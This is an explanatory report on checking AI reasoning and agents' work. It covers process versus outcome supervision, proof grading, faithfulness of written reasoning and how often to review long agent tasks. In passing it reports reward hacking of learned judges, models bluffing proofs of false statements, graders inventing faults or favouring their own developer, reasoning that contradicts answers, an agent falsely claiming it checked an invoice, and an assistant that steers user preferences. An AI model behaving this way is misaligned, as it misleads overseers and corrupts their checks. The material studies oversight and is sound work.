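Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome supervision with process supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. For outcome supervision, they had a model attempt each problem many times and trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained the same model on step-by-step solutions written by people. In the test, each version attempted every problem 96 times and gave its most common answer. People then checked a sample of 200 right answers from each version for wrong steps.

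| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process supervision | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two models got almost the same number of answers right. But out of 100 problems, the model trained with outcome supervision produced about 15 right answers with faulty reasoning, and the one trained with process supervision produced about nine. An outcome check would pass all of these answers. The size of the gap is uncertain because the readers often disagreed. Both readers found a wrong step in 7.9% of the outcome-supervised model's right answers, and at least one reader did in 31.7%.

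At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that process supervision also led to clearly better final answers. They tested models based on GPT-4 on MATH, a much harder set of problems. They trained only a reward model, which scored another model's solutions and picked the best from as many as 1,860 attempts at each problem. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to train it. It picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems, well ahead of a reward model trained on final answers. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the scores were 72.9% with step labels and 63.8% with final-answer labels.

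Uesato and colleagues had also used reward models to pick solutions, and found little difference. Models trained on step labels left 14.1% of final answers wrong, against 14.8% for those trained on outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the number of step labels, since Uesato and colleagues had them for only 1,560 solutions, about a fiftieth as many as they did. In smaller experiments, Lightman and colleagues found that a few step labels gave similar results to many outcome labels, and that step labels gave better results when both kinds covered the same solutions. Lightman and colleagues' harder problems may also have contributed to the difference.

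Step labels carry more information than outcome labels, especially on hard problems. If nine in ten solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that one more is wrong gives about 0.15 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Learning which of 16 equally likely steps went wrong first gives four bits. A model trained only on outcome labels has to infer which step was wrong.

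Lightman and colleagues scored every choice by its final answer, so their result doesn't show how many of the right answers came from bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues' smaller study is better evidence on that question.

### Training on final answers takes over

Training on final answers spread anyway in 2025, because it worked very well and needed no step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that DeepSeek rewarded for correct final answers, code that passed tests, and output that followed a set format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math contest whose answers are all numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

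DeepSeek gave several reasons for not using a learned judge of steps. A model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of reasoning better (a form of reward hacking), and retraining the judge to prevent this is expensive. DeepSeek also thought that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model discovers. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company also reported that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct.

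Models that score well on final answers can still do badly when their reasoning is graded. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs. Some of these models matched top human contestants on AIME, which grades only final answers. Each model made four attempts at each problem, and two experts graded each attempt. The best model got 30% of the marks, and seven of the 11 got less than 5%.

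The models almost always presented their proofs as complete. Many of the faults were habits that do little harm when only the final answer counts. For example, models checked a pattern on a few small numbers and asserted that it always held, or dismissed a crucial step as trivial. One model correctly worked out that every even number solved the problem, then gave only the number 2 as its final answer, apparently because its training had rewarded it for ending with a single answer.

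Models have since become much better at writing proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USA olympiad. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open model, got full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in a system that repeatedly reviews and revises its solutions. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 also solved every problem in that contest, but none of 18 runs with weaker models solved Problem 3.

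A model that can prove true statements may still produce "proofs" of false ones. MathArena's researchers altered statements from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 under 5%. Newer models may do better. But someone who doesn't know whether a statement is true can't learn much from a model's proof of it without checking the argument.

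### Accuracy can rise while reasoning gets worse

Outcome supervision can also damage sound reasoning. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, tested this with chess, because a chess program can check each claim a model makes about a position. They trained two small models on 10,000 worked analyses that each compare three possible moves, estimate the chance of winning after each one, and choose the best. They then continued training with rewards either for the final move alone or for the final move and every claim the program could check.

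| Model and training | Chose the best move | Choice agreed with its own analysis | Average error in estimated winning chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, worked analyses only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 31 points |
| then rewards for the move | 53.4% | 72.1% | 45 points |
| then rewards for the move and the claims | 53.6% | 97.8% | 22 points |
| Llama-8B, worked analyses only | 21.5% | 97.8% | 35 points |
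| then rewards for the move | 54.1% | 31.2% | 73 points |
| then rewards for the move and the claims | 54.5% | 98.5% | 29 points |

With rewards for the move alone, the Llama model chose the best move two and a half times as often as before, but 69% of its choices contradicted its own analysis. Those contradictions would have misled anyone who relied on the analysis to understand the move. Adding rewards for the claims fixed this without reducing accuracy. However, the models are small, and the method only works where a program can check the intermediate claims, which is possible in chess and bookkeeping but mostly not in market research.

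### Learning to judge steps from verdicts on results

Outcome supervision had the opposite effect on a model that checks work. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model read a solution, reason about it, label each step right or wrong, and then judge the whole solution. They rewarded the model only when its final verdict was correct, but its step labels improved too, because examining the steps is a good way to reach the right verdict.

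They tested this on ProcessBench, where a checker has to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is low if the checker does badly on either flawed or sound solutions. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the score of a model with four billion parameters from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 79 without special training. An older model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels scored 56.5.

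Fan and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how much the checker's written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ *A* − *B* − *C*.

*A* is the uncertainty about whether the solution is right before the checker reasons about it. *B* is the uncertainty that comes from the checker's wrong verdicts. *C* is the uncertainty about the result that would remain if we knew which steps were right. Suppose half of the solutions are right, so *A* is 1 bit, and one verdict in ten is wrong, so *B* is 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are right nearly settles whether the answer is right, so *C* is close to zero and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If *C* were 0.6 bits, as it might be for an agent's work, the limit would be negative and would not guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

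The method can fail even in mathematics. One weaker model's verdicts improved while its step labels got worse, apparently because it had learned a shortcut to the verdict. Without written reasoning, the step labels barely improved.

### What step checks cost

**Labelling effort.** Checking a worked solution means reading hundreds of words or more, compared with a few characters for a final answer. Lightman and colleagues collected over a million step labels to get 800,000 usable ones. They admitted only labellers who matched the researchers' judgments at least 75% of the time on a screening test.

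Checking steps adds less work when there is no answer key, because someone has to read the solution to judge it anyway. That reader can stop at the first mistake, as Lightman and colleagues' labellers did. Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing the most convincing wrong solutions for labelling made the labels 2.6 times as efficient. Programs that check claims, as in the chess experiment, need no human labels, and Fan and colleagues needed only verdicts on whole solutions.

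**Invented faults.** A checker can reach the right verdict for made-up reasons. DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning on the grounds that final-answer rewards can't train a model to write proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). The researchers trained a model to grade proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and saw that it could earn full reward for a correct low grade while listing faults that did not exist. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real. By the second model's scoring, the quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the grades stayed as accurate.

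If an AI reviewer reports a fault that doesn't exist, an agent that acts on the report may change code that was already correct. Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, so a person with little time can leave the search to the AI reviewer and check only the faults it reports.

Checking steps can lead reviewers to reject sound work, because a correct step may look wrong if it is unusual or if the writer left out a detail. Lightman and colleagues tried to limit this by not showing labellers a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

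*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) shows how much sound work a strict checker can reject. Its system, based on Nvidia's Nemotron models, won a gold medal at the 2026 international olympiad with 30 of 42 points. Two versions of the model each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were favourable. The developers tested this rule on 300 proofs, and a jury of three other companies' models decided which proofs were right.

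| Favourable judgments required | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strict rule suited the contest because accepting a wrong proof ended the search for a correct one, while rejecting a correct proof only prolonged the search. The developers chose difficult proofs for the test, so the percentages would differ on ordinary work.

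Even if a checker like this rejects most good work, a business can use it by having a person review only what it rejects. Suppose Job 2 (invented) had a free automatic checker with the error rates in the table above. Those rates come from proofs and are only illustrative here. Each human review costs $50 and catches 60% of the faults in the work reviewed.

| Policy | Changes a person reviews each month | Monthly gain if a missed fault costs $5,000 | Monthly gain if it costs $20,000 |
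|---|---|---|---|
| No checker, review everything | 200 | $2,000 | $38,000 |
| Checker requires 16 of 16 | 163 | $3,700 | $39,300 |
| Checker requires 14 of 16 | 120 | $4,000 | $33,900 |
| Checker requires 12 of 16 | 64 | $5,800 | $32,600 |

If each fault costs $5,000, the most lenient rule is best because it saves the firm the most reviews. If each fault costs $20,000, only the strictest rule is better than having people review everything.

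### How far step judges agree with experts

Proofs in ordinary language have no final answer to compare and can't be checked mechanically, as Lean's kernel checks formal proofs, so grading them tests how well a judge can follow the steps. AI graders did this badly in 2025. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution, but two of them consistently gave far too many marks, up to 22 times as many as human experts did. The third, o4-mini, was closer to the experts but favoured answers from models made by OpenAI, its own developer.

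A year later, the scores from MathArena's panel of three AI judges came within one percentage point of the human-reviewed score for each of three models on the 2026 USA olympiad. But individual judges were sometimes far off. Claude Opus 4.6 scored its own proofs at 59% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them at 66%, while GPT-5.4 matched the human-reviewed score of 47%.

AI judges still miss some of the same errors. At the 2026 international olympiad, the Nemotron system's checker and the separate jury of models both gave too much credit to its proofs for Problems 3 and 6. The official graders gave each proof one point out of seven. In the test on 300 proofs, all 16 judgments were favourable to a proof that depended on an invalid symmetry argument and reached a false conclusion, as were eight extra judgments by a third version of the model.

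Experts do not agree perfectly either. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted subtle errors in solutions to olympiad problems and had two experts grade 48 of the solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts' grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

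### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Checking the steps means checking what the model wrote, which may not be how it reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that most of a language model's reasoning happens in its neural network's activations, and that the written steps don't necessarily represent it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

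Contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer give a minimum rate of unfaithful reasoning. In the chess experiment, after training on moves alone, 28% of one model's moves and 69% of the other's disagreed with the analysis before them, so the analysis can't fully explain those moves. Kim and colleagues found similar contradictions in a much smaller model on school mathematics. After outcome supervision, 76% of its final answers were right, but 38% did not match the conclusion of its reasoning. These shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of all its answers were right but contradicted the reasoning before them.

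Agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer is weaker evidence, because the model could settle on an answer first and then write a consistent argument for it, and a reader would see nothing wrong. Training models to write checkable steps makes contradictions rarer but can't rule out arguments written to fit the answer.

A model's reasoning can also be hard to read. An early version of DeepSeek-R1, trained almost entirely on final answers, mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but the model slightly less accurate.

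It's therefore safer to check what an agent did than what it wrote about its reasons. In Job 1 (invented), the accounting system's log records which invoices the agent opened and what it entered. If the agent writes "I checked this against the original invoice" but the log shows that it never opened the invoice, the reader knows the statement is false. Code has the same advantage, because the computer will run exactly what the reviewer reads, even if the agent's explanation of why it wrote a line is unfaithful.

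### Finding the first wrong step in an agent's record

Models are much worse at locating errors in an agent's record than in a mathematical solution. Fan and colleagues also tested their checkers on AgentProcessBench, which contains records of agents searching for information, using software tools and serving customers. Before training, three small models correctly identified the first wrong step 41.5–43.7% of the time. Training on verdicts raised this to 45.0–49.1%. Larger models might do better.

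Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to how agents fail. A wrong mathematical solution usually contains a mistake at a specific step. An agent may fail without any clearly wrong step in the record, because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence, or spent its time on a fruitless search.

People also find errors inconsistently, even in short solutions. In Uesato and colleagues' study of grade-school problems, the two readers agreed on only about a quarter of the solutions in which either saw a wrong step. Long agent records are likely to be harder to check.

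In the coding-agent failures described earlier, the decisive error typically came about nine steps before the first visible sign of trouble, so a reader who checks only the last few steps before the error message will usually miss it.

Testing can sometimes replace reading. If the firm in Job 1 (invented) saves a copy of the new records after each of the 16 steps, a clerk can trace a failed reconciliation by halves. The clerk tests the copy from step 8, then the copy from step 12 if that one is right or step 4 if it is wrong, and finds the first bad copy in four tests. This works only if the test can be run on a half-finished migration and the error stays in the records once made. The search finds only the step where the records first went wrong. If the agent misread its instructions at step 3 and acted on the mistake at step 9, the search leads to step 9, and someone still has to read back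 from there.

### When to read the steps

Uesato and colleagues recommend judging outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and judging steps otherwise. In Job 1 (invented), comparing every field is a nearly complete measure of the migration's success, so the firm gains little by reading the log of a run that passes. The firm should read the script if it plans to reuse it, since the comparison covers only the records the script has already processed.

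The code in Job 2 is always meant for future cases. Tests cover the payments that someone thought of, but the service will handle others for years. Reading the code is most useful where the tests cover little and the input varies widely. It is least useful for a function if a computer can test every possible input.

The firm in Job 3 has no usable outcome check, so it has to check the steps. It needs the sources as well as the claims, because a true claim may have come from a source that doesn't support it. A reader who finds one such claim has reason to distrust the others from the same search.

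Step checks are also better when the agent can influence the measure of its success. Uesato and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an assistant trained to maximise users' satisfaction, which might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. An outcome check would count the resulting rise in ratings as an improvement. Judging each action separately would not reward the assistant for changing what users want later.

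Step judgments can also help people decide which answers to trust when there is no answer key. Uesato and colleagues had a model withhold the 30% of its answers that a step-trained reward model scored lowest. The share of wrong answers fell from 14.1% before withholding to 2.7% among the answers that remained. Someone with 100 answers could use the 70 that scored highest and work through the other 30 by hand.

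## How often to check during a long task

In a long task, each step builds on the ones before it, so nobody can set a doubtful step aside and carry on with the rest. The firm in Job 1 (invented) can check its migration once, after step 16, or stop the agent several times along the way. Each stop takes time, but an error found early spoils less work. People who run large computers face a similar choice and have a formula for how often to save a long computation in case the machine crashes.

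### Saving work in case of a crash

When a program runs for weeks on hundreds of processors, at least one processor will probably fail before the program finishes. Operators therefore save a copy of the program's state, called a checkpoint, at intervals and restart from the latest one after a crash. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat.

Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, give a short derivation of the best interval. Suppose a program works for a time *W* between saves, each save takes a time *C*, and crashes happen once every μ hours on average. Saving then takes up a fraction *C*/*W* of the working time. A crash comes halfway between two saves on average and wastes *W*/2 of work, which amounts to a fraction *W*/(2μ) of the time. The total waste, *C*/*W* + *W*/(2μ), is smallest when the two parts are equal. This gives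 the Young-Daly formula:

*W* = √(2μ*C*)

The derivation assumes that the system detects every crash immediately and that saves take little time compared with the gap between crashes. Restarting also takes time, but it takes the same time after each crash whatever the interval between saves, so it does not affect which interval is best.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies the formula to a cluster of 504 GPUs that trained a language model with 102 billion parameters in late 2025. In 1,294 hours of training, 23 runs ended abnormally, or one every 56.2 hours on average. Each save took 18 to 32 seconds, depending on the phase of training.

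| Phase of training | Time per save | Best interval | Actual interval | Time wasted at best interval | Time wasted at actual interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 s | 45 min | 134 min | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Second | 32 s | 60 min | 199 min | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Third | 30 s | 58 min | 82 min | 1.7% | 1.8% |

In the first two phases, the operators saved about a third as often as they should have. In the third phase, the interval between saves was 40% longer than the best one, but this wasted only an extra 0.1% of the time. Rough estimates of the crash rate and of how long a save takes are therefore enough to get most of the benefit.

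Lablup treats these intervals as reference points because real crashes don't happen as evenly as the formula assumes. Operators stopped some of the 23 runs just after a save, which lost almost nothing, while some unexpected failures lost two or three hours.

### Errors that give no sign

Processors sometimes return a wrong result without signaling an error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that such faults caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from Google's Gemini team that silent faults could affect Gemini's training every one to two weeks.

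Xia and colleagues planted faults in the training of two small language models and tracked the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. Many faults caused a large jump in the loss that then faded. Faults in the part of the calculation that determines which earlier words the model attends to barely moved the loss at first but left the most damage at the end of training. An operator who watches only for sudden jumps would miss these most damaging faults.

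Saving copies does not by itself protect against silent errors. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) explain in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* that the latest copy may already contain the error, so the operator has to keep several. Suppose a system keeps its last five hourly copies, and errors take two hours on average to be detected, with exponentially distributed delays. For up to about 14% of errors, every copy will be bad and the program will have to restart from the beginning. Even when a good copy exists, the operator needs a way to identify it.

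The remedy is to verify the state just before saving it. If the check passes, the new copy is good. If it fails, the program returns to the previous copy, which passed its own check. A silent error always comes to light at the end of a segment, however early it happened, so it wastes the whole of *W* instead of half. With a check that takes a time *V*, the total waste is (*V* + *C*)/*W* + *W*/μ, and the best interval is

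*W* = √(μ(*V* + *C*)).

For the same overhead and the same frequency of errors, this is about 71% of the Young-Daly interval.

A long task can have more checks than saves. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues calculate that adding two checks between saves is worthwhile if a check takes less than a third as long as a save. A check that takes very little time can run continuously. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious changes to the model during training and recompute only the latest step when they find one.

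Like an unverified copy, an AI agent's latest saved work may be unsafe to resume from. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an approved version of a document, then saves an experimental edit that fails a required check, and then a tool stops working. Resuming from the newest copy would bring back the failed edit, and starting again would repeat work that someone has already approved. The agent should resume from the approved version, provided that the approval still applies.

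### A formula for agents

Zhao, Guo and colleagues derived the best checking interval for an agent whose steps depend on each other. They assume that:

- If the earlier steps were right, each new step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others.
- A wrong step spoils everything after it.
- A check never makes a mistake, and it costs the same as *c* of the agent's steps, however many steps it covers.
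- If a check fails, the agent goes back to the last point that passed and redoes the whole segment.

Suppose the agent has *n* steps to do and someone checks its work after every *k* of them. One attempt at a segment costs *k* + *c*, because the agent does *k* steps and the checker then checks them. The attempt passes only if all *k* steps are right, which has probability (1 − ε)^*k*. The agent therefore needs 1/(1 − ε)^*k* attempts on average. There are *n*/*k* segments, so the expected total cost is

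*T*(*k*) = (*n*/*k*) × (*k* + *c*) / (1 − ε)^*k*.

Calculus gives the interval with the lowest cost:

*k* = ½ × (√(*c*² + 4*c*/β) − *c*), where β = −ln(1 − ε).

When errors are rare and each check takes little work, this is close to √(*c*/ε). That matches the formula for verified checkpoints, since 1/ε is the average number of steps between errors.

Suppose Job 1, an invented example, has 16 steps, each with a 5% chance of going wrong, and a check takes as much work as four steps.

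| Check after every | Steps the agent runs, including repeats | Checks | Total cost, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 16.8 | 16.8 | 84 |
| 2 steps | 17.7 | 8.9 | 53 |
| 4 steps | 19.6 | 4.9 | 39 |
| 8 steps | 24.1 | 3.0 | 36 |
| 16 steps | 36.4 | 2.3 | 45 |

Checking every step wastes almost no work, but each check takes as much work as four steps. With a single check at the end, the agent runs more than twice as many steps as the job needs, because most full attempts fail. The formula gives a best interval of seven steps, which doesn't divide evenly into 16, so the firm should check after steps 8 and 16. Checking every four steps takes only 9% more work, so the firm doesn't need to know the error rate exactly. If the agent's error rate fell to 1% per step, a single check at the end would take the least work, equivalent to 23 steps, compared with 26 if the firm also checked halfway.

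When a check fails, the firm could instead search saved copies of the records by halves, as described earlier. That would take three more checks, which cost as much as 12 steps, and would save at most seven steps of repeated work. At these prices, redoing all eight steps is cheaper.

Errors cluster after a wrong step, but this doesn't affect the formula because the first error in a segment already spoils the segment. The formula does assume that the error rate after a correct step is constant. Zhao and colleagues show that if this rate varies, the expected cost lies between the formula's values for the lowest and highest rates. If Job 1's rate varied between 3% and 8%, the expected cost of checking every eight steps would be between 31 and 47 steps.

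The more serious assumption is that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. But an agent that keeps misreading the old system's date format will fail every time until someone finds the wrong step and tells it what to change.

### When the checker reads every step

The formula applies only to checks that take a fixed amount of effort, such as comparing two totals. Reading the agent's log takes more effort the longer it is. If the effort is proportional to the number of steps, checking every step takes the least effort overall.

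Suppose reading the log of each step takes a quarter as much effort as doing the step. Reading all 16 logs then takes as much effort as four steps, whether the checker reads them in one sitting or one at a time. Checking after every step also means that an error spoils one step instead of up to 16. In Job 1, the total effort would equal 21 steps with a check after every step, 25 with one every four steps, 30 with one every eight and 45 with one at the end.

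Most checks by people take some effort to start and more for each step read. A clerk who stops other work to look at a migration has to remember what the job was and open the right files before reading anything. If that takes as much effort as two steps of the migration, and reading each step takes as much as a quarter of a step, the best interval between checks is about five steps.

A firm can also use a light check and a thorough one together. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong. The light check takes a fifth as much work as a step, catches 99% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. The thorough check takes twice as much work as a step and catches every wrong one.

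| Policy | Cost per step of finished work |
|---|---|
| Thorough check every 5 steps | 1.81 |
| Two cheap checks on every step | 1.63 |
| One cheap check on every step, thorough check every 51 steps | 1.41 |

The benefit depends on how well the low-effort check catches wrong steps. If it caught only 60% of them, as in the earlier examples of repeated checks on one output, it would reduce the effort for Job 1 only from 36 steps to 34.

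### Testing the formula on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested their predictions on the 16-step arithmetic chains described earlier, in which GPT-6 Astra got 4.9% of steps wrong. In each step, the model multiplied the previous result by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. Asking it for a yes-or-no verdict on a result used 87.4% as many tokens (the units in which models read and write text) as doing a step.

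They used the calibration data to choose a policy before the main test, with a target of at most one failed chain in ten. The candidates included unchecked work, majority votes over repeated attempts, checks on single steps and checks on segments. They chose to check after every four steps and return to the last good result if the check failed. Only one of 100 new chains failed under this policy, which also required the least work of the policies that met the target. The predicted and measured amounts of work were both 25.2 steps, with a 95% confidence interval of 24.1 to 26.4 for the measured amount.

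On a separate set of 100 chains, the model succeeded 51 times without checks. Checking every four steps therefore almost doubled the success rate and cost about 58% more than running 16 steps unchecked.

Another experiment measured costs at three prices for a check. The formula predicted the cheapest of the tested intervals each time.

| Cost of a check, in steps | Predicted best interval | Measured best interval |
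|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 |

These results support the formula's arithmetic, but the task made checking unusually easy. In the experiment with three prices, the checker was a program guaranteed to be correct, and the researchers assigned its price. In the main test, a program did part of the checking, and its work wasn't included in the cost. Each step multiplied a number by one constant and added another, so several steps in a row were equivalent to a single step with different constants. The program worked out those constants, so checking four steps was no harder than checking one.

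Few office tasks have such a shortcut. Reconciling accounts comes close, because a clerk can compare the balance after 50 entries as quickly as after five. But that check has the gaps in coverage described earlier, and the formula doesn't account for errors that a check misses. If the check after step 8 accepts a bad migration, the agent builds the second half of the task on it.

### When a person does the checking

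A person who finds a mistake doesn't usually send the agent back to redo a whole segment blindly. In their study of eight people, Zhou and colleagues saw a repeated pattern:

1. **Confirm.** The person compares the latest result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If something is wrong, they go back through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. **Correct.** They tell the agent what to change.
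4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the work from the wrong step onwards.

Each person oversaw five tasks. All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 went on to a diagnosis and 33 to a correction. The most common mistake was a mismatch between the agent's description and its action. In one travel task, the log recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

The pattern didn't always hold. In three trials with the cooking game *Overcooked*, people saw that the result was wrong but could not find where the error had started. They had noticed odd moves earlier and assumed the agent would fix them. In two document tasks, people downloaded the file and corrected it themselves because the mistakes were minor.

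Zhou and colleagues built a scheduling method around this cycle. It needs estimates of the chance that each step is right, the time a person takes to confirm a result, the time they take to inspect a step during diagnosis, and the time the agent takes to redo a step. The method works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. For each earlier point, it assumes that the work up to there is correct and tries every place for the next check.

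To find the expected time for each choice, the method starts with the time the confirmation takes. If the work is right, it adds the shortest expected time from the new check to the end, which it has already calculated. If the work is wrong, it considers every place where the first mistake could be, weighted by probability, and adds the time to diagnose and correct the mistake, redo the steps and finish the task. It keeps the choice with the shortest expected time and moves one step earlier. Programmers call this dynamic programming.

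The checks don't have to be evenly spaced, because each step can have its own error rate. In a simulated 16-step task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the method put more checks among those four. When all steps were equally reliable, it checked almost every step if accuracy was 70% or lower, and only at the end if accuracy was 99%. When confirming became slower as the task went on, it spaced the later checks further apart.

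The estimates can also change as the work goes on. Suppose a firm initially believes that an agent gets 90% of steps right, and gives that belief the weight of ten observed steps. After 20 correct steps, the estimate rises to 29 out of 30, or 97%. If a check takes as much work as four steps, the formula then gives an interval of about nine steps between checks, up from between four and five. One participant compared this to managing a new employee, whose intermediate work the manager checks until the employee has done the job correctly several times. The firm should return to the shorter interval when the agent starts a different kind of work, because the record may no longer apply.

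### The study with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end, the usual arrangement in the agents they had reviewed. Each of the 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played *Overcooked*. Each step took a fixed time, and the researchers chose where the mistakes occurred. Each participant did every kind of task with both schedules, with different content but the mistake in the same place.

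Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with one check at the end. The time saved was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for *Overcooked* and 7.5% for image editing, and it depended heavily on when the mistake happened.

| Position of the mistake | Change in time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
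| Late | 4.5% more |

If an agent makes a mistake early, a person who checks only at the end finds it after the agent has built nearly the whole task on it. Intermediate checks only add time when the mistake comes late, because there is nothing to find yet. Participants also confirmed results 38% faster when they had only a few new steps to consider.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred one check at the end and two had no preference. Most did not feel that the checks interrupted their work. Some wanted fewer checks on tasks that looked simple, such as filling a shopping cart, although agents often fail at these.

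The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the runs behind the 13.5% figure all contained a mistake. In a run without mistakes, extra checks can only add time. The simulated agents got between 87.5% and 93% of their steps right, so only about a third of runs would have finished without a mistake. A more accurate agent would have more such runs.

The figures also include the time participants spent waiting. The agent's work took up 78% of the average task, and much of the time saved came from the agent having less work to redo. Someone who does other work while an agent runs for two hours loses less by waiting than someone who watches one for four minutes, and may lose more from each interruption. The method can account for this if the estimated confirmation time includes the time needed to return to other work.

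Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the exact placement of the checks matters, which the comparison with one check at the end doesn't show. They simulated 5,000 runs of each schedule that placed checks at random steps, and their method was slightly faster than the best of these schedules. Choosing a sensible number of checks therefore seems to bring most of the benefit, and a firm could get that much by checking at regular intervals.

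### Actions that nobody can undo

All of these methods measure a mistake by the time it takes to redo the work. That is reasonable for a spreadsheet error, but not for a mistaken payment, an email to the wrong person or a deleted file. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such harms, and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

A mandatory check has to come before the action. Suppose the last step of the migration in Job 1 (invented) pays the suppliers from the new records. The time-only schedule has checks after steps 8 and 16, so the second would come after the payment. When the payment is made, there is a 30% chance that at least one of steps 9 to 15 was wrong. A check after step 15 takes as much work as four steps, so it is worthwhile if paying from faulty records would lose the firm the equivalent of more than about 13 steps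 of work. Recovering money from several suppliers would almost certainly take more work than that.

As agents become more reliable, the ordinary interval between checks grows faster than the need for a check before the payment shrinks. If the agent got only one step in 1,000 wrong, the time-only formula would put checks about 61 steps apart, and a 16-step migration would need just one, at the end. The chance of an error in steps 9 to 15 would be about 0.7%. Checking before the payment would still be worthwhile if a mistake cost more than the equivalent of about 570 steps of work, which is plausible if each step takes a few minutes and the payments are large.

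The person who approves the payments should see the actual list of suppliers, amounts and bank details, and evidence that the earlier steps were right. The approval should cover only that list. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* warns that an old approval may have expired by the time an agent resumes from a saved state. If a manager approves the list on Monday and a supplier changes its bank details on Wednesday, the agent should not pay from Monday's list on Thursday.

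Going back to a saved state can cause harm after an irreversible action. Suppose the agent pays half the suppliers and then crashes. If it resumes from a copy saved before the payments, it will have no record of them and may pay those suppliers again. The firm can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and having the bank or payment system refuse any number it has already processed.

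Firms can reduce the number of mandatory checks by changing the order of the work. If the agent prepares each payment as a draft and sends all the payments at the end, one approval covers the whole batch. If it pays each supplier as soon as it has moved that supplier's records, someone has to approve every payment separately or accept the risk of unchecked payments.

This arrangement covers only the irreversible actions that someone expects. No schedule based on the task description would have put a check before the deletion of experimental data described earlier. The firm therefore also needs limits on what the agent can do. If the system blocks deletions, payments and outgoing emails until a person approves them, someone checks each one when the agent attempts it, even if nobody planned a check at that step.

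## Errors that surface late

Some errors get past every check during a task and surface weeks or years later. The longer they stay hidden, the more harm they usually do.

### How delay raises the cost of a miss

So far, a missed fault in Job 2 (invented) has cost $5,000 and surfaced after 30 days on average. Suppose the $5,000 covers $2,000 for engineers to repair the fault and $100 a day in wrong charges. A fault that stays hidden for six months then costs $20,000. In the table, 2% of changes are faulty, and a $50 review catches 60% of the faults.

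| Days hidden without review | Cost of a missed fault | Break-even error rate | Gain or loss from reviewing a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,100 | 4.0% | −$25 |
| 10 | $3,000 | 2.8% | −$14 |
| 30 | $5,000 | 1.7% | +$10 |
| 90 | $11,000 | 0.8% | +$82 |
| 180 | $20,000 | 0.4% | +$190 |

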